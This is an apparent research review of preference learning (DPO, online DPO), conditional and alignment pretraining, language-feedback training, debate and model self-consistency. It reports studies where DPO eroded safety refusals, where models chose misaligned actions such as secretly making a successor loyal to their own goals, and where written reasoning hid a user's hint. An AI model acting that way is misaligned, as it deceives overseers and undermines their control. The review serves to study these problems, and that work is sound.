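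This happens because of how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score rises when the model's internal state moves in that vector's direction. DPO moves the state along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. Suppose the preferred token "No" is (−2, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (−3, 1), and "Yes" is (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), and a step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

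For longer answers, Razin and colleagues use the model's internal states as it processes each answer to score how similar the two answers in a pair are. Pairs with high scores contribute most to the displacement. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the fall, and worked better than the usual remedy of adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer.

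### Whether the models failed to learn people's values

Ranking accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has learned our values, so a score of 40% doesn't show that it hasn't. One reason is the effect of length. Another is that DPO has a second way of ranking answers, the implicit reward, which for an answer y is β log[p(y)/r(y)]. In the worked example, once the rejected answer's log-ratio has shrunk from 10 to 2, the implicit reward favors the preferred answer by 0.8, although the model's own probabilities still favor the other. The model has learned something about what people prefer, but not enough to reverse its original ranking. Chen and colleagues reply that ranking accuracy matters more in practice, because users receive answers drawn from the model's probabilities, not from the implicit reward. They also say that they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

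"Our values" is a loose description of what the data contain. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when groups of people disagree, DPO's implicit reward ranks each answer by how often a random person would prefer it to a random alternative. This ranking, known in voting theory as a Borda count, ignores how strongly people feel. In their example, one group strongly favors long summaries, another strongly favors short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO ranks medium first, even though short and long summaries both satisfy people more on average. The ranking also depends on which alternatives the dataset includes. In another example, raising one answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. Even a model with perfect rankings could therefore misrepresent the people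 who rated the answers.

Chen and colleagues briefly discuss safety. They warn that poor rankings can cause "strong negative feedback loops" when models judge other models' answers or help to train themselves. The study doesn't provide enough evidence for this, because a model acting as a judge usually writes a verdict, and it might judge well even if its probabilities for the two answers are in the wrong order. Their other concern is better supported. They point out that the win rate can fall while the loss improves, and conclude that "we still do not understand the behaviors of preference learning". The drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found is stronger evidence of a safety problem than any ranking score, because it is a change in what the model does.

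### Training on the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues take their results as a reason to use better reference models and to train on fresh answers from the model itself. Chen worked on the second idea at Meta as a joint first author of *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Offline training uses answer pairs that all exist before training starts, while in online (or on-policy) training the model writes new answers at every step, and a reward model or an answer checker sorts them into preferred and rejected. The researchers also tried a compromise in which the copy of the model that writes the answers is updated only every few steps.

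The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, online DPO's win rate was 56.6% higher in relative terms than offline DPO's, averaged over two judges. On a set of math problems, the original model got 47.4% right, offline DPO 53.7% and online DPO 58.7%. A semi-online version, which updated the copy of the model that writes the training answers only every 100 steps, got 58.9%, so those answers need not come from the latest version of the model. The probability of the preferred answers did not fall much in the online and semi-online math runs, unlike in the cases that Razin and colleagues describe.

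The improvement did not carry over between tasks. A model trained online only on chat prompts dropped from 47.4% to 35.0% on the math problems. Chat answers also grew longer because the reward model tended to favor length. The models trained on math chose next tokens with much less variety. The study covers one starting model and does not measure ranking accuracy, so it leaves open whether online training corrects wrong rankings or improves answers another way.

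### Bringing preferences into pretraining

The other suggestion, a better reference model, leads back to pretraining. Before the ranking study, Chen co-wrote *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which tested ways to keep models from acquiring bad habits during pretraining. In the most successful method, conditional training, an automatic scorer rates each sentence of the pretraining text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns from both kinds of sentence, and when it later generates text, it starts from the "good" marker.

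Text from an ordinary model averaged 0.0141 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, while text from the conditional model averaged 0.0011. On a measure of leaked personal information, where lower is better, a model trained conditionally from the start scored 0.0013, and one switched from ordinary to conditional training halfway through the data scored 0.0018. The gap was wider when the feedback came only in the last tenth of training. The conditional models did about as well as ordinary ones on language tasks, but not on writing code. Deleting the bad text instead reduced general ability in two of the three settings.

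The "human preferences" here were scores from a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a checker of Python style, and the researchers used the same tools to evaluate the finished models. The models had only 124 million weights. They also remained vulnerable to deliberate attack. Another model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, and over ten rounds the scores kept worsening without leveling off.

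Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a related idea on models with 6.9 billion weights. They added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from sources that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the rate from 45% to 31% on the first set of questions.

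The difference survived later training. After identical fine-tuning and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the other. This fits the ranking study's account of DPO as leaving much of the reference model's behavior in place, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO because the safety examples in the later training mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, not deception or power-seeking. However, a model pretrained on extra documents about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned after the later training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. All of these figures come from choices between two written options, so they don't show what the model would do as an agent.

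## Written feedback to models and the reliability of their reasoning

When people choose between two answers, they give the training process at most one bit of information. A written comment can carry much more. Chen co-wrote several papers on training models with such comments and helped develop a method for doing so, called imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

### How a comment becomes training data

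*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer et al., 2023) applied ILF to short Python programs. One task asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers. That gives the right answer for the example in the task description, where every number is positive, but for the list −5, 0, 2, 3, 4 it would give −3 instead of 9. A failed test shows only that something is wrong, whereas the annotator's comment explained that the program must ignore negative numbers and zero, which takes one extra line of code.

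ILF uses comments like this in five steps:

1. The model writes several programs for each task, and the researchers keep the tasks where every attempt failed.
2. A person picks one failed program and writes a comment on what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second copy of the model, the refiner, reads the task, the failed program and the comment, and writes corrected versions.
4. Unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and check its outputs, weed out the corrections that still fail.
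5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the tasks and the surviving corrections. They leave out the comments, so the model learns to write a correct program without one.

The model had 6.1 billion weights, and the tasks came from a benchmark for beginning programmers. The researchers fine-tuned the refiner on 44 examples in which people had written both the comment and the correction. The refiner then fixed 78 of 128 other programs, and the researchers trained the final model on only those 78 corrections. The table shows how the model did on 100 other tasks after different kinds of training.

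| Training data | Solved on first try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 59% |
| Refiner's corrections, from human comments (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Corrections written by people | 33% | 68% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Comments and corrections by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model | 19–25% | 55–59% |

ILF's lead over human-written corrections is small for a test of 100 tasks, and it disappears when the model gets ten tries. More surprisingly, training on the benchmark's own solutions, which are also correct, made the model's first tries worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that these programs were too unlike what the model would write. The refiner's corrections start from the model's own mistakes, so the model has less to change.

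The refiner's success depended on what the comments said. Before fine-tuning, it fixed 13.8% of programs within ten tries when given the right comment, but only 4.0% when given a comment about a different program. InstructGPT's comments were worse than people's. In a sample of 50 from each source, the human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's 1.1, and 14% of InstructGPT's listed nothing to fix even though the program had failed its tests. However, InstructGPT also wrote the corrections in that comparison, so its comments may not be the only reason for the low scores.

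Chen and colleagues say that training used just 122 comments, 44 for the refiner and 78 for the final model. That count excludes the comments on the 50 programs that the refiner failed to fix, though someone had to write those too. Each annotated example took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average. That price included a written correction, which ILF does not need if a capable refiner is already available. The refiner also did worse when a comment addressed several bugs.

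The researchers call ILF "a weak version of scalable oversight", because people can improve a model just by evaluating its work, and the model makes the corrections itself. "Weak" is accurate because the annotators could understand the programs, and unit tests caught most of the bad corrections. A developer who wants to correct a misleading answer or a flawed research plan may have neither advantage.

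### Summaries, where there are no unit tests

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used ILF to summarize Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator described the most important flaw in a model's summary. The model wrote five revisions, and instead of using unit tests, the researchers had the same model pick the revision that best followed the comment. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

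Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on human-written summaries instead, the figure was 28.9%. Each number has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries for each post. This worked better than ILF alone, which learns from written comments, but it required generating 64 summaries every time. When the reward model picked from 64 summaries by the ILF model, evaluators preferred the result to human summaries 50.8% of the time, so the two kinds of feedback evidently provided somewhat different information.

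Much of the improvement in the revisions did not depend on the comments. Evaluators preferred the revised summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a comment, and 63.9% of the time when it had one. The comment made more difference to the flaw it described, which the model fixed 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without it.

### Whether model-written comments have caught up

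Angelica Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model-written feedback to narrow as models improved, and it has. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Lili Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model with 235 billion weights criticize the answers of one with 8 billion. The smaller model answers a question, reads the criticism and tries again. Training then makes it more likely to give its good second answers on the first try. In another version, the smaller model also learns to predict the criticism.

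On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the smaller model scored 5.8% before training. It scored 37.3% after training with rewards alone, and 80.2% and 88.0% with the two methods that used written criticism. The gains in competition math were much smaller. On one test, scores rose from 52.6% with rewards alone to 54.8% and 56.7%. The first method did worse when the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. It did better than a version that, like ILF, imitated only the successful second attempts and so learned nothing from the failures.

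Model-written comments are therefore good enough to train a smaller model, at least on tasks like these. But Song and colleagues did not compare them with human comments, and their critic was far larger than its student. In scalable oversight, by contrast, the person who comments may be less capable than the model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tries to get more use out of scarce expert comments. It puts an expert model's comments into the prompt of a weaker model, which then grades answers during training. If the expert's scores for those answers fall significantly, the grader gets new comments.

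Users still notice problems that models miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 cases in which real users had objected to a chatbot's answer. When revising the answers, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the user's comment and 89% with it. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 26% without the comment and 53% with it. An AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, but it agreed only weakly with a human on this data. It agreed well with a human on a second set of answers, in which the researchers had planted errors. On that set, comments raised Gemini's rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and Qwen's from 42.7% to 77.9%, though a model had written those comments.

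The researchers also asked a stronger Gemini model to judge which of two revisions was better overall. When Gemini 3 Flash had fixed a planted error only with the comment, the judge preferred the fixed answer just 54.6% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge would underestimate how useful the comments were.

Other comparisons suggest that models now comment too much. *GoodPoint* (2026) reports that human reviewers of scientific papers made 5.66 separate points on average, while GPT-5.2 made 20.72. Participants complained that some of the models' criticisms seemed hallucinated. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), models' comments on fiction were usually specific and often useful, but people were more willing than the models to say that a story had no problems.

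Models can also fail to use good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten tries at each problem. After each wrong answer, another model with access to the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the solution. These explanations helped. On a hard math test, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% with them, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model leveled off below the score it could have reached by using all the feedback. For two versions of Claude 3.7 on four of the tests, failure to use clear and accurate feedback was the main cause of 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the test and the version.

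Jiang and colleagues could not explain the resistance. It did not depend on the model's confidence or the topic's familiarity, and different models resisted feedback on different questions. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates probably do not hold for current ones. Developers can't fix the problem just by making models more compliant, because people also give mistaken feedback. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained to follow criticism may also follow mistaken criticism.

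### When people cannot check the answer

ILF's annotators could read the programs they commented on. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), which Chen co-wrote, instead studied people who had too little time to check an answer properly. The questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and each had one correct and one incorrect option. Writers who had read the story argued for each option and chose passages to support it. Judges then had 90 seconds to pick an answer.

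Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the chosen passages, and some saw the passages and the arguments. Judges were most accurate when they saw the passages without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the story. A quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

People wrote all the arguments, so the experiment did not test whether AI debaters would be honest or persuasive. The two sides also wrote independently, so neither could point out errors in the other's case. A follow-up without Chen, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did no better.

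Debate has worked better with AI models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a programming task or logic puzzle and defend its answer, while a critic gave reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

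The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judges mostly summarized the criticism and did less checking than when there was no critic. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement over a single written critique. These results give some support to oversight through comments, but the tasks were in code and logic, where a judge can test a specific claim, such as an input on which a program fails. A reader with 90 seconds and a long story has much less opportunity to check claims.

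### Whether a model's answers agree

People who rely on a model's explanations also need its answers to be consistent with each other. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defines self-consistency as giving equivalent answers to questions that mean the same thing, and tests two kinds.

A model has hypothetical consistency if it can correctly predict its answer to another question. If it answers "What is the best movie of 2022?" with *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, it should give the same film when asked what its response to that question would be.

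Compositional consistency means that the model's answer to a problem stays the same when its own answer to one step replaces that step. For (2×3)+(6/2), the researchers ask for 2×3 and for the whole sum in separate prompts. If the model answers 6 to the first, they also ask for 6+(6/2). The test counts a model as consistent if it gets the step right and gives the same answer to both versions of the whole problem. Here is how it would classify some invented answers:

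| Answer to 2×3 | Answer to (2×3)+(6/2) | Answer after substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Consistent |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | Consistent, though wrong |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | Inconsistent |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | Inconsistent |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | Counted as neither |

In the fourth row, a model gives 5 for 2×3 and 8 for the whole sum. Its answers are consistent with each other, but the test counts them as inconsistent because the step is wrong. The consistency score therefore partly measures correctness. Chen and colleagues found that the score and correctness rose together roughly linearly across models.

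GPT-4 was consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic. No model reached 65% consistency on a second task, turning questions about US geography into database queries. In about 90% of the arithmetic failures, the model got the step right but gave different answers to the two versions of the whole problem, as in the third row.

To test hypothetical consistency, the researchers gave a model the start of a text and asked it to pick its own continuation from five options. The other four came from three other models and the original text, so guessing would score 20%. The GPT-3 model davinci-003 scored 26–37%, and smaller GPT-3 models did no better than guessing. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on dialogue when the continuations were six words long. The other three models were much weaker, though, so GPT-4 may have done well partly by choosing the most fluent option.

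The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The arithmetic problems used numbers up to 999 and could have several layers of brackets, which most people couldn't work out in their heads either. Current models usually write out intermediate steps for such problems and can reuse a result instead of working it out again. The 2023 scores are therefore a poor guide to how consistent current models are.

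Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that the steps on the page are not the ones that led to the answer. For example, a model might choose an answer because the user hinted at it, then write a plausible derivation that never mentions the hint. A consistency test could miss this because the model's answers might agree every time. One way to check is to change a written step and see whether the final answer changes too.

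### Asking a model about itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, showed that training can improve hypothetical consistency. They asked models to predict details of their own answers to a given prompt, such as the second character. Training on such questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompts it had not trained on.

The researchers then checked whether the models had learned only general patterns in their own behavior. They trained GPT-4o on records of Llama 70B's behavior, and it predicted that behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama, trained on records of its own behavior, was correct 48.5% of the time, although it is the weaker model. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues conclude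 that the models have some access to facts about themselves that are not in their training data.

The models lacked that access on the questions an overseer would most want to ask. They could not predict features of longer answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no special insight into whether they would give in to pressure. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, did slightly better at 76.5%. For that question, another model trained on the first one's behavior is at least as good a source as the first model's own report.

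A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake twice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs of this when they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which had fixed a planted error. Gemini was less accurate on errors that it had needed a comment to repair itself, picking the fixed revision 72.2% of the time, compared with 87.7% for errors that it had repaired without one.
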